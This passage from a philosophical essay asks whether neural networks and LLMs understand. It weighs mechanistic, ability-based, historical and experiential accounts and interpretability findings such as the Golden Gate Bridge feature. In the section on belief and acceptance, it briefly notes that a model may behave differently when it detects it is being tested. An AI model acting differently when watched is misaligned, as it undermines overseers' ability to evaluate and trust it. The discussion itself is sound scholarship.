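Freeborn also separates tacit from symbolic understanding. A physicist who catches a ball relies on a model of its flight that she couldn't write down. That tacit model would probably be wrong on the Moon, where Newton's equations would still work. Symbolic models are also easier to share, criticize and extend. Scientists have traditionally prized understanding that is symbolic, reductive and unifying, but Freeborn counts the tacit kind as genuine. Otherwise he would have to deny that people understand most of what they do skillfully.

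### A doughnut and the orbit of Mars

Freeborn tests his account on four networks, two of which he uses to study geometry. In the first, the target is the surface of a doughnut, or torus. The function

F(x, y, z) = (2 − √(x² + y²))² + z² − 0.7²

is zero on the surface, negative inside the dough and positive everywhere else. Freeborn gave a small network with 4,481 adjustable numbers the value of F at 262,144 points in a box around the torus. Nothing in this training data mentioned a hole. Afterwards, a standard program built a surface out of triangles where the network's output was zero. For such a surface, corners minus edges plus faces gives a number χ, and the number of holes is (2 − χ)/2. Here χ was 0, so the surface had one hole. Freeborn concludes that the network has structural understanding of the torus's topology, which it acquired from purely local information.

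Freeborn's own fourth condition makes this doubtful. The network takes a point and returns a number, and its output doesn't include the number of holes. In one footnote, Freeborn describes the program that extracts the surface as a tool of the human investigator; in the next, he includes it in the system that derives the number of holes. If the program is the investigator's tool, the system doesn't derive the property. If it is part of the system, the condition is met, but ordinary geometry software has done the counting. Any close enough fit to F would also have produced the hole, so the result shows little more than that the network fitted F well, which it could do without understanding that the shape has a hole.

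For the second case, Freeborn returned to Brahe's data, using 12 observations of Mars when it stood opposite the Sun in the sky and 10 further measurements of its direction. He built two systems that predict where Mars will appear on a given date. The baseline system fits the planet's longitude and latitude directly as curves over time. It reproduced the recorded positions, interpolated between them and captured the loops in which Mars seems to move backward. The other system first computes where Earth and Mars would be on simple orbits around the Sun, then computes the direction from Earth to Mars. It arrived at an orbital period of 687.05 days for Mars, against a modern value of about 687, and an eccentricity (how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096, against about 0.093.

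Only the second system represents the shape of the orbit, so it is ahead of the baseline in the way Kepler was ahead of Brahe. But Freeborn built the ellipse into it, and training only had to find which ellipse fitted best. He points out that Kepler also searched a limited range of curves, and he grants that it is debatable how much credit the learned part deserves. The comparison does show that a system's variables limit what it can come to understand, since the baseline would have no variable for the shape of an orbit however much data it received.

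### Why the understanding tends to be fractured

Freeborn thinks that deep networks often have real understanding but that it is usually fractured, meaning that they handle a subject with many separate pieces that each work locally. He cites a 2018 experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network on even numbers alone to return whatever number it received. The network handled other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones, so it had learned a real pattern much narrower than the rule.

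He expects fracture to show up in five ways:

- The network's internal variables don't match the natural variables of the subject.
- It has many local rules and no small set of general principles.
- A slight change in the input can move it from one piece to another and change its behavior abruptly.
- It relies on patterns that hold only in its training data.
- It mixes distinct properties together, so that it can't reuse them separately.

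Freeborn's *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* gives three reasons why patchworks are so common. First, they are available because large networks can fit almost anything; researchers have trained them to reproduce random labels without error. Second, they are easy to find because training makes small adjustments and reaches local fixes before general rules. Third, they are stable because the training objective does not push the network to reorganize once a patchwork gets the training examples right.

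A network can still learn a general rule if the subject has one simple enough for it to represent and something in training favors simplicity. Both conditions held for the network that learned clock arithmetic. Its training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and without it such networks keep memorizing indefinitely. In LLMs' training, arithmetic is mostly incidental. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that LLMs solve sums with a "bag of heuristics," including neurons that fire when a number falls within a certain range.

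The argument from stability fits small networks better than LLMs. A network that has memorized its few thousand training sums has no errors left to correct, but an LLM always mispredicts some tokens, so training keeps pushing it to improve. That pressure may not be strong enough to unify its arithmetic, since sums make up little of its training text. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for sums, months and hours, which suggests that LLMs reuse some components across subjects. Their understanding may be less fractured than the phrase "bag of heuristics" implies.

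Freeborn concedes that much human understanding is probably piecemeal too, so in his account fracture lowers a system's grade but doesn't disqualify it. Showing that networks are more fractured than people would require a comparable measure of fracture in people, which he doesn't offer.

### Three dimensions in reply to the Chinese Room

Such grades still put systems on a single scale, from less understanding to more. In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim rejects that scale and criticizes a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In the experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols to answer written questions. The answers are so good that readers outside think a native speaker wrote them. The person still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

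Kim argues that the story persuades us because of how we picture the room. We imagine fixed rules for separate symbols, in which "mountain" and "river" have no systematic relation, and a person with no idea what the symbols are about. He thinks that this was a fair picture of AI in 1980 but is a poor one of networks that learn. He proposes to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a profile,

U = (S, M, P).

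S (structural) measures how well a system's internal states preserve relations in the world. M (self-modeling) measures whether the system's reports about its own states depend on those states. P (phenomenal) measures whether there is subjective experience. In Kim's view, the Chinese room scores high on P, because the person inside is conscious, and close to zero on S and M. Modern LLMs have substantial S, a little M and an unknown P.

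Kim takes P from the person and S from the book, and his placement of the room is open to question because he assumes that the book captures no structure. That would be plausible if the book were a table of conversations like Block's, but a usable book that let someone answer any question about Chinese geography would have to reflect how the places are related. Searle could also reply that a network's weights are just another program, however the network acquired them. Kim claims only to show that Searle's conclusion needs a new argument when people apply it to learning systems, not to refute it.

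For S, Kim relies partly on findings that different models come to represent things in similar ways. What he wants to establish is that, for any two things a and b,

R_Z(f(a), f(b)) ≈ R_W(a, b),

where the left side is the similarity between the model's representations of a and b and the right side is their relation in the world. The experiments compare models with one another, not with the world. Kim argues that the world is the best explanation of their agreement, since it is the only thing that models trained on images and models trained on text have in common.

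That inference is premature, because people chose what to photograph as well as what to write, and models may reflect the same habits of selection. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two models can have similar geometries without being sensitive to the same property of the input. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against a related inference, from agreement among models to a claim about the unified nature of reality. Kim reports that correcting for model size removes much of the overall similarity between models, though items that are close together in one model still tend to be close together in another. His better evidence comes from inside single models. Llama-2, for instance, represents the coordinates of places it has encountered only in text.

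The evidence for M is thinner. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept, such as telescopes, to a model's activations and checked whether the model reported it. Kim's minimal test for self-modeling is

Pr(report c | add the pattern for c) > Pr(report c | add a random pattern).

The models passed under some conditions, but even the most capable one named the concept only about 20% of the time with the best settings. In 2025, Song and colleagues tested 21 open models and found no sign that they had privileged access to their own knowledge of language. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rates the mechanistic evidence for world models as "growing" and the evidence for self-knowledge as "sparse."

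M also may not belong in a measure of how well a system understands something other than itself. Kim gives the example of a chess player who takes in a position at a glance but can't explain her judgment. She scores high on S and low on M, yet most people would say she understands the position very well. M may be better seen as the system's understanding of itself.

### How the accounts grade one network

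We can compare the accounts directly on the clock-arithmetic network, because three of them discuss a network of this kind and we can apply Tamir and Shech's factors to it as well. Freeborn trained his own version to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. He trained it on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Like the original, it memorized these long before its accuracy on the rest rose close to 100%.

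Every account ranks the late network above the early one. An ordinary test on unseen pairs gives the same ranking, so this agreement is no argument for looking inside the network. The accounts differ over what the late network has achieved. Beckmann and Queloz credit it with the crystallized form of principled understanding, their top tier. Freeborn calls it an especially clear case of structural understanding, because the network's scores for each answer follow the same symmetry as the rule. He also uses it as his example of a network that overcame fracture. But he finds no sign of a general grasp of arithmetic, and nothing in the network corresponds to Gauss's step of explaining why the rule holds.

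By Tamir and Shech's factors, the network is reliable, uses the relevant information (the sum of the two inputs), and represents that information compactly. Its robustness is unknown until someone checks whether it learns subtraction faster than an untrained network does. Kim cites a network of this kind as evidence that rules can emerge without anyone writing them, so it earns some credit on S. It can output only numbers, so it cannot report on its own states and scores zero on M.

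These differences matter when we compare the network with an LLM that does sums by heuristics but can also discuss them. The LLM would do better on robustness and self-modeling and worse on structure. Tamir and Shech don't say how to weigh their factors against one another, and Kim doesn't treat his dimensions as quantities to add up, so neither account gives an overall ranking of the two systems. On both Freeborn's account and the three-tier account, the small network understands its own task better than the LLM does, although it has no token for any number above 112.

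## The case for judging understanding by ability, history or experience

Some philosophers think that understanding clock arithmetic consists in being able to do things like explain it, correct a pupil's mistake and work out what would change on a clock with thirteen hours. They would deny that a network which can only output numbers understands it better than an LLM that can also do these things. Others add that a system needs the right history or has to be conscious.

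### Use, explanation and what-if questions

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known argument for the ability-based view in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). One person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another watches and suddenly says that he can go on. Perhaps the formula

aₙ = n² + n − 1

has occurred to him. Perhaps he has noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or perhaps nothing in particular came to mind and he simply writes 41. Wittgenstein denied that understanding the series is the same as having the formula occur to you, because it could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. A rule in the head still has to be applied, and a second rule for applying the first would raise the same problem again.

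As Chen and colleagues explain, later writers extended Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use to the claim that understanding is use. On this view, someone understands the word "bottle" when she can use it appropriately in different contexts, whether or not she has a particular internal representation of it. Beckmann and Queloz quote Wittgenstein's remark that understanding is "seeing connections," but his views fit poorly with trying to find those connections by examining a system's internal mechanisms.

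His argument works better against a formula than against a circuit, because a formula does nothing until someone applies it, while a network can use a circuit to produce an answer without anyone interpreting it. An ability theorist can accept this and say that the circuit matters only because of what it enables the network to do.

The philosopher Alison Hills says more exactly which abilities understanding requires. Suppose a pipe burst overnight because the water in it froze and expanded. On Hills's account, someone who understands why it burst can follow the plumber's explanation and give it in her own words. If she hears that the water in a pipe will freeze, she can conclude that the pipe will probably burst, and if she finds a pipe burst after a freezing night, she can say why. She can do the same for similar cases, such as a full bottle of water in a freezer. A person who has merely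 memorized the plumber's sentence can do little of this.

Beckmann and Queloz think that the clock-arithmetic circuit provides the abilities Hills has in mind, because the network gives correct answers to sums it has never seen. But drawing conclusions in new cases is only part of her list, and the network can't follow or give an explanation. Hills was writing about people, who usually have these abilities together, and we can't tell from her account how much credit to give a system that has only some of them.

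In *Understanding: not know-how*, Emily Sullivan accepts that understanding why something is so involves constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions. But she argues that these are the same cognitive abilities involved in ordinary knowledge of facts, not the practical abilities involved in knowing how to do something. Because she still ties understanding to abilities, her argument does little to support judging it by internal structure instead.

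James Woodward's test is whether one can answer "what if things had been different?" questions. It is easier to apply to machines, and more demanding than a test on new examples. EQUATION can predict a fall of any duration, but it accepts only a time as input, so nobody can ask it how far the object would have dropped on the Moon. Someone who looked inside would find the strength of gravity in its formula. By Woodward's standard, though, EQUATION understands how distance depends on time but not how it depends on gravity, because it can't use that part of its formula to answer such questions.

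Ability theorists make the same objection to any correct inner model that never guides what a system does, like the law of gravitation in the head of someone who keeps misapplying it. They argue that we attribute understanding in order to know whom to rely on, and an unused model gives us no reason to rely on whoever has it. Smith (2014) combines the two views in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, holding that to understand why something happens, one must both represent a successful explanation and be able to form rational intentions with it across a range of conceivable conditions. A homeowner who can recite why pipes burst but would never think of draining them before a frost would fail his test.

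Defenders of internal criteria mostly agree that an internal model that the system doesn't use shouldn't count as understanding, which is why they intervene on features as well as probing for them. The remaining dispute is whether a model that the system does use counts in its own right or only because of the behavior it makes possible.

### A ranking built on answers

An ability-based account can have levels too. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2025) rank how well a person or a model understands an algorithm, based only on answers to questions. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The method divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the answer is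 3, the last remainder before 0.

| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Correct answers for simple inputs | Find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Showing the steps | Do the same for 462 and 948, with working |
| 3. Representation | Instructions that work for every input | Write a program for any two integers |
| 4. Exemplification or explanation | Finding an input with a given property, or explaining the method to a particular audience | Find the number below 55 that takes the most steps when paired with 55 |
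| 5. Extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning | Working out the effect of changing the input or the method | Decide whether doubling the larger number always adds divisions |

The definitions are precise enough to test. For Level 1, there must be some limits M₀ on memory and T₀ on time such that

answer(x) = f(x) whenever M(x) ≤ M₀ and T(x) ≤ T₀,

where f(x) is the correct output and M(x) and T(x) are the memory and time that the algorithm needs for input x. Reid and Vempala admit that a hard-coded script could reach all of the first three levels.

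The upper levels require more than running the procedure. The answer to the Level 4 question is 34. Dividing 55 by 34 gives 1 and leaves 21, dividing 34 by 21 gives 1 and leaves 13, and so on, so the numbers shrink as slowly as they can. Someone who sees this doesn't have to try all 54 candidates. The Level 5 claim is false because 3 and 2 take two divisions, while 6 and 2 take only one.

Reid and Vempala adopt the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding something is being able to manipulate one's representation of it to make useful inferences. This idea refers to the inside of a system, but like Wilkenfeld, they place no conditions on how the representation is built, so a system's answers alone determine its level.

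To check the scale, they gave 34 students on algorithms courses questions about Euclid's method or a harder algorithm for sending as much flow as possible through a network. They excluded students who said they didn't understand the algorithm or who had answered fewer than half the questions, leaving 13 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students. Scores fell steadily from the first question to the fifth. The doctoral students did better than the undergraduates on the fourth and fifth questions, but the groups didn't differ significantly on the first three. This fits the idea that the upper levels measure something that further training adds, though 23 students is a small sample.

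They then tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between 2022 and 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 on every question. GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students, who were significantly better only at Level 5. These models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of what LLMs can do now.

Their mistakes are still informative, because the order of difficulty was different for models and people. The models wrote nearly perfect code (Level 3) but made more mistakes when they had to carry out the algorithm on particular numbers (Level 2), while the students did better at carrying it out. Level 3 is defined to include the two levels below it, so it is unclear what level to give a model that can write the program but can't reliably follow it. A separate score for each ability would describe such a model better than a single level.

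One task was to give a network on which the flow algorithm would find exactly six routes that each add to the flow before it stops. Six of nine students described six parallel paths from start to finish, and the other three didn't try. None of the models' networks worked. Reid and Vempala conclude that the models couldn't manipulate their representation of the possible inputs to find a shortcut as the students had. But this is a claim about the models' internal workings, and the only evidence for it was their answers. The models might equally have lacked the idea of parallel paths, or had it and failed to turn it into a list of connections.

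Reid and Vempala suggest that the models were good at code because their training data contained so much code for these algorithms. The models may therefore have been repeating what they had seen. Reid and Vempala reply that the numbers in the questions were random, so the models almost certainly hadn't seen the exact questions before, and that students have also met the relevant facts in their courses. This reply is fair for the questions with random numbers, but weaker for explanations of Euclid's method, which a model could adapt from the many in its training data.

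Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem with professional exams. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. We trust a law graduate with that score because people who earn it usually have relevant knowledge and experience and can deal with new cases. An ability theorist has to show that a model with that score has the same wider abilities, and a ranking that holds for students isn't enough to show this.

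### Belief or mere acceptance

Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede make a different case for behavior in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a draft from May 2026. They criticize a common way of looking for mental states in LLMs. Researchers take a list of features that philosophers associate with a mental state, such as belief, and check whether some internal state of the model has them. On one such list, beliefs should be mostly accurate, fit together, occur across subjects and guide behavior. If an internal state meets all four conditions, researchers conclude that the model has beliefs.

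Friedman and Duede object that acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes from belief, would meet these criteria just as well. A defense lawyer may take it for granted that her client is innocent while she prepares the case, without believing it. What she accepts guides what she does, has to fit with the other things she accepts, and can concern any subject. The difference from belief appears only when circumstances change. Her belief about her client depends on the evidence and stays the same when she goes home, but what she accepts depends on the stakes, so she may no longer take his innocence for granted if he asks to look after her children. A probe that detects whether a model treats a statement as true would give the same result for belief and acceptance, so Friedman and Duede think researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does.

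The lists are also open to interpretation. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude writes rhyming couplets and found that it represents possible final words before it writes the line. Even a word it doesn't use can affect how the line develops. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as a sign that the model's plan lacks the commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede point out that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps another available, so the same finding could make the model look more human. The internal evidence can't resolve this disagreement because it is about what commitment involves.

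They want research to start from behavior, and they give an example from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. Researchers had studied the fish's responses by applying signals across the whole body. They didn't realize until they watched the fish hunt that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

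Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as an LLM's environment. They propose varying the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request it receives, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. They also want severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested.

In one study they recommend, researchers asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and their choices had shifted. This finding is useful to anyone who relies on a model over a long conversation, and the researchers didn't need to examine the models' internals to reach it. But the study doesn't separate belief from acceptance, since debate and reading supply new arguments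 as well as a new context. To do that, researchers would have to hold the evidence fixed and change only the stakes.

They could also record the model's activations while they did so. If one internal state changed with the evidence and another changed with the stakes, the model would have separate states that work like belief and acceptance. Friedman and Duede's argument is therefore a stronger objection to checking a state in one narrow setting than to looking inside the model at all, and they agree that mechanistic research is worth pursuing. They also acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it, which is a reason not to rely on behavior alone.

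Friedman and Duede write about belief, desire and intention, but their criticism applies to the three-tier account too, because Beckmann and Queloz also compare a feature with a list of things that concepts do. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does well on that list, but we know less about how it behaves in the variety of conversations that Friedman and Duede have in mind.

### The right history

Two systems could have the same mechanism and abilities but different histories. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that gets to know a patient called Alex over many sessions. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in the same internal state. If we want to say the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., whom it has never met, our reason must be its history. Chen and colleagues know of no general theory of understanding based on history,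 but many philosophers think what a word refers to depends on the word's history. On this view, "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because a chain of speakers connects our use of the name to the man.

Critics of LLMs often appeal to history. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text, the form of language, can't learn what language means. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) supports a similar conclusion with a thought experiment in which an intelligent ant and a human take in the same output from an LLM. Each interprets it with their own, completely different concepts, and each has the impression that the model understands. According to this argument, the text fits both interpretations, so nothing in it determines which one is right, and a model that has only text can't know either. On this view, understanding language requires understanding the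 world first.

A defender of internal criteria can first question the facts. *Large Language Models Understanding* also claims that current LLMs evidently have no set of interrelated abstract concepts. That is hard to maintain now that researchers have found features in LLMs and changed the models' output by intervening on those features. Many models also connect to the world through more than text, having trained on images, learned from people's feedback or used tools such as search engines.

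Even a model trained only on text has some connection to what the text is about. People who had seen strawberries wrote about them, and the model learned from what they wrote. Critics answer that such a model still lacks sensory contact with the world or the intention to communicate. The first objection seems to apply in much the same way to a person who learns about Napoleon from books, since none of us has met him.

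Beckmann and Queloz also borrow a reply from Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. Some philosophers hold that an internal state represents strawberries if a process of selection gave it that function, as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. Training is such a process because it strengthens whatever reduces the model's errors. A feature that training has selected for tracking the Golden Gate Bridge therefore has the function of representing the bridge, and if it becomes active for something else, the model has made a mistake.

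Anyone who gives this reply concedes that history matters. If a computer fault happened to produce a file with exactly the same weights as a trained model, no selection would have shaped its features. On this theory, those features would have no functions and would represent nothing, although the two models would answer every question alike. Anyone who finds that absurd has to explain representation without appealing to training. The alternative is to accept it and give up judging understanding by mechanisms alone.

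The best compromise may be for history to determine what a system's understanding is about, and for mechanisms or abilities to determine how good it is. That fits the case of Alex, where the therapist's history determines whom it understands but not how well. It also fits synthetic data, the machine-generated text on which developers now train some models, which can improve a model's performance even though it weakens the link to the world. Performance can collapse when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones, but ordinary tests would reveal that without a separate requirement about history.

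### Whether understanding has to involve experience

Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter lacks the experience that understanding love requires, not that she misuses the word. Understanding a friend's grief may also require some sense of what grief feels like. Even in astronomy, a person who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth seems to gain something when she sees them represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. If what she gains is a conscious act of imagination, a system without consciousness might lack it, however good its model of the solar system is.

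The August 2026 paper *Six misconceptions about large language models* accepts part of this view. It distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. It credits LLMs with rich internal representations and considerable powers of abstraction, but not with consciousness.

Defenders of internal criteria can reply that they are concerned with functional understanding, and for most subjects this is a good answer. We don't check what a student experiences while doing modular addition before deciding whether she understands it. People also often feel that they understand things they don't, so the feeling is a poor guide. And there is no accepted way to measure experience, so if understanding required it, we couldn't tell whether any AI system understood anything.

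Chen and colleagues suggest a different answer for love and grief. Perhaps having been in love is the only way to form a good internal model of love, but the understanding is the model, not the experience that produced it. Consciousness would then matter as part of a system's history. An LLM might acquire some of the same model from the writings of people who have been in love, and researchers could test how much it had acquired.

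This answer seems incomplete for grief. A bereaved person who asks a chatbot how long sleeplessness usually lasts needs only a system that answers such questions correctly. But if she wants to talk to someone who knows what grief is like, a system with a better model of grief won't meet that need.

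## Whether learned features count as concepts

The bottom tier of the three-tier account depends on the claim that some of a model's features work like concepts. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a concept, so the feature may count as one under some definitions but not others.

### What having a concept requires

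Ruth Millikan thinks a concept lets its owner keep track of one thing through many appearances, an ability she calls same-tracking. You can recognize your brother by his face, his handwriting or his voice on the phone, and you can use what you learn from his letter when you next see him.

Gareth Evans added a requirement about combination in 1982, now known as the generality constraint. Someone who can think that Ann is tall and that Bob is happy must also be able to think that Ann is happy and that Bob is tall. In symbols, a system that can think

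F(a) and G(b)

must also be able to think

G(a) and F(b).

If an animal had a single inner signal for "food here" but could not represent food anywhere else or anything else here, it would not have the concept of food.

Christopher Peacocke and Robert Brandom tie concepts to inference. Brandom imagines a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. He denies that the parrot has the concept of red because, although it sorts red things as well as a person does, it never concludes that they are colored or that they aren't green.

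Many philosophers also require that a concept can be misapplied, as when someone mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk. If her inner state stood for whatever set it off, it would stand for both dogs and dimly lit foxes, and she could never be wrong.

Jerry Fodor set out five conditions in 1998, some of which Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, later turned into experiments:

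- Concepts are particular mental items that act as causes and effects.
- They apply to things in the world.
- They are constituents of thoughts and of one another, and a whole gets its content from its parts.
- People learn quite a lot of them.
- They are public, so two people who share a concept have the same type of item in mind.

Inference is deliberately left off this list. Fodor thought that if inferences determined what a concept is, two people with different beliefs about dogs could not share the concept of a dog. Philosophers disagree about the conditions, so a feature that fails one may still count as a concept on a respectable view.

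### The experiment on the bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and the bridge feature came from the largest. The researchers wanted to show that the text refers to the bridge when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the output in a matching way.

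The researchers first checked whether the feature responds to the bridge in different forms. They gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and deleted any English in parentheses. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Among the features that responded to a picture of the bridge but not to one of the singer Taylor Swift, the bridge feature ranked first.

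To measure how specific the Golden Gate Bridge feature was, researchers asked a second model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active. The scale ran from 0, for text unrelated to the bridge, to 3, for text that "Golden Gate Bridge" described exactly. The strongest activations all fitted the description well. Weaker ones also occurred for other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

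The researchers then steered the model with the feature at ten times its normal maximum. The model claimed to be the bridge and described the bridge's orange color, towers and cables. The researchers had named the feature by looking only at inputs that activated it. Steering it in conversations where it would otherwise have been inactive therefore tested a prediction based on that name, and the prediction could have failed.

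The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature", because most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Weak activations are much more common than strong ones. Templeton and colleagues had been less worried about weak activations because the strongest ones affect the model's behavior most. A commenter on the post replied that this may not be enough to explain a circuit. If a later part of the model adds the bridge feature to a feature for positive sentiment, we can't interpret the sum when the bridge feature is weakly active unless we know what its weak activations mean.

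Neuroscientists have had the same trouble naming brain regions, because the stimulus a region responds to most doesn't establish its function. One region in humans responds more to faces than to other objects, so researchers called it the fusiform face area. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) recounts that later studies found it also responds to cars in car experts and to birds in birdwatchers, which led some researchers to conclude that it handles expert recognition in general.

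Same-tracking also requires the feature to respond whenever the bridge is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure because they had no unbiased way to generate texts about the bridge. The Wikipedia sentences are a fairly easy test, since they name the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz mention that the feature also responds to "the colored bridge in SF," which is better evidence because the phrase doesn't name the bridge.

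| Condition | Evidence on the bridge feature | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks one thing across appearances | Responds to names, descriptions and pictures; nobody has measured how often it misses | Largely met |
| Recombines freely | Active in sentences on many subjects, with no test of how it combines | Untested |
| Supports inferences | Steering brings up the bridge's color and towers, but there is no test on a chain of reasoning | Mostly untested |
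| Can be misapplied | Depends on whether training gave the feature a function | Disputed |
| Acts as cause and effect (Fodor) | Text and pictures activate it, and raising it changes answers | Met, but only at abnormal strength |
| Applies to things in the world (Fodor) | Responds most strongly to one real bridge | Met, if tracking through text and pictures is enough |
| Is a constituent of thoughts and other concepts (Fodor) | No direct test | Untested |
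| Is learned (Fodor) | Nobody programmed it | Met |
| Is public (Fodor) | No test of whether other models or people have the same type | Untested |

### Fodor's conditions in networks that name pictures

Lovering and Pavlick tested Fodor's conditions on networks that classify images. They drew simple pictures that varied in layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (oval, rectangle or polygon) and edge (clean or fuzzy). Each of the 18 combinations was a class with a made-up name and 1,000 training images. A "dax," for instance, shows clean-edged ovals in a horizontal row. The same picture with rectangles is a "blick," and with a different layout it is a "slup" or a "surp."

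Lovering and Pavlick left out the condition that concepts are learned, since nobody disputes that networks learn, and turned the other conditions into four tests. They used five networks. Three had already been trained on large collections of photographs, two of them with captions, and the other two learned only from the study's own pictures.

The researchers first tested whether the names depended on the right visible properties. When they changed one property and kept the rest the same, the networks named about 98% of the pictures correctly. They then made color a misleading clue by giving 99% of the training pictures in each class the same color. The networks that had trained on photographs still got about 75% right when the color no longer matched, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

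Next they checked whether networks represent "horizontal" the same way in every combination. For example, they trained a probe to recognize layouts using only clean-edged ovals, then tested it on other shapes. It was right about 75% of the time and did better when its training examples were more varied. In the third test, they deleted the layout information from a network's activations. Probes could then barely detect the layout but could mostly still detect the shape and the edge, so the parts were largely separable.

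All five networks failed the fourth test, which checked whether these parts cause the answer. After the researchers deleted the layout information, the classifier that names the pictures should still have told a dax from a blick, which differ in shape, but should have had to guess between a dax and a slup, which differ only in layout. Instead, it still recognized layouts far more often than chance. So although the activations contained a reusable representation of "horizontal," the classifier didn't depend on it.

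Perhaps the networks had a separate item for each whole class and used that to choose the name. But the deletion method may also explain the result, because it removed only the most prominent direction that separated the layouts. When Lovering and Pavlick removed more directions, the networks got worse at everything. In earlier layers, they found that the networks recognized the parts before the wholes, as Fodor would expect. Until the last layer, though, the probes for the parts and the classifier for the whole mostly made mistakes on different pictures. This result is a reason not to call a feature a concept just because a probe can read it, but it is weak evidence that networks lack concepts.

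### What a feature has to do inside the model

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together are enough for an internal state R to represent something, z. R must carry information about z; the system must be able to exploit that information; doing so must enable robust behavior related to z; and R must play a part in the mechanism that produces this behavior. Yetman measures information as

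I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z),

where H(R) is our uncertainty about R, and H(R | z) is what remains of it once we know z. If half of a set of texts mention the bridge and a feature is on for exactly those texts, knowing whether a text mentions the bridge removes all our uncertainty about the feature, and I is one bit.

Carrying information about something is far from enough to represent it. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink the printer had in stock. It represents the streets because people use it to find their way. If they used it only to soak up spills, it would carry the same information without representing the streets.

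The bridge feature clearly carries the information, and steering shows that it can affect the output. But Yetman's last two conditions concern how the model ordinarily deals with the bridge. To test them, researchers could turn the feature off, ask the model where the bridge is or what color it is, and see whether the answers get worse. Templeton and colleagues came closer to this with a feature that responds to errors in computer code. It was active when a program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not when an English sentence contained the same typo. When they raised the feature on a correct program, the model invented an error message. When they set it well below zero on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have had without the error. Raising and lowering the feature both had the expected effects on the task it seems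 to be for, so the evidence that the model uses it is better than the evidence that it uses the bridge feature.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. An intervention may show that a part matters without showing what it does, and other parts may compensate when researchers remove it. If Claude could still describe the bridge without the feature, related features might simply have compensated for its absence.

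Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks two questions about relations between internal states. The first is whether the model's processing is sensitive to the relation. Neurons might differ slightly in color in a way that mirrors something around you, but no process in the brain responds to their color. The second is whether the model succeeds because the relation matches something in the world. For example, language models tend to give similar activations to the names of similar colors. This may result from how people use color words, and the match with the colors themselves may be a side effect that doesn't explain the models' success.

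### What would count as a mistake

Yetman thinks a state can be a representation even if it can't be wrong. He imagines a map of Toronto that gets the highways right and everything else wrong. A driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with this map as with a perfect one, so Yetman thinks accuracy and error don't by themselves explain success and failure. But many philosophers hold that a state that can't be wrong isn't about anything. On their view, the bridge feature is about the bridge only if there is a standard by which it can be wrong.

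Mollo and Millière think training can set a standard for when a feature is wrong. If training gives a feature the function of tracking a particular bridge, then responding to something else is an error. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they also require the feature to carry information about the bridge through the right kind of causal connection.

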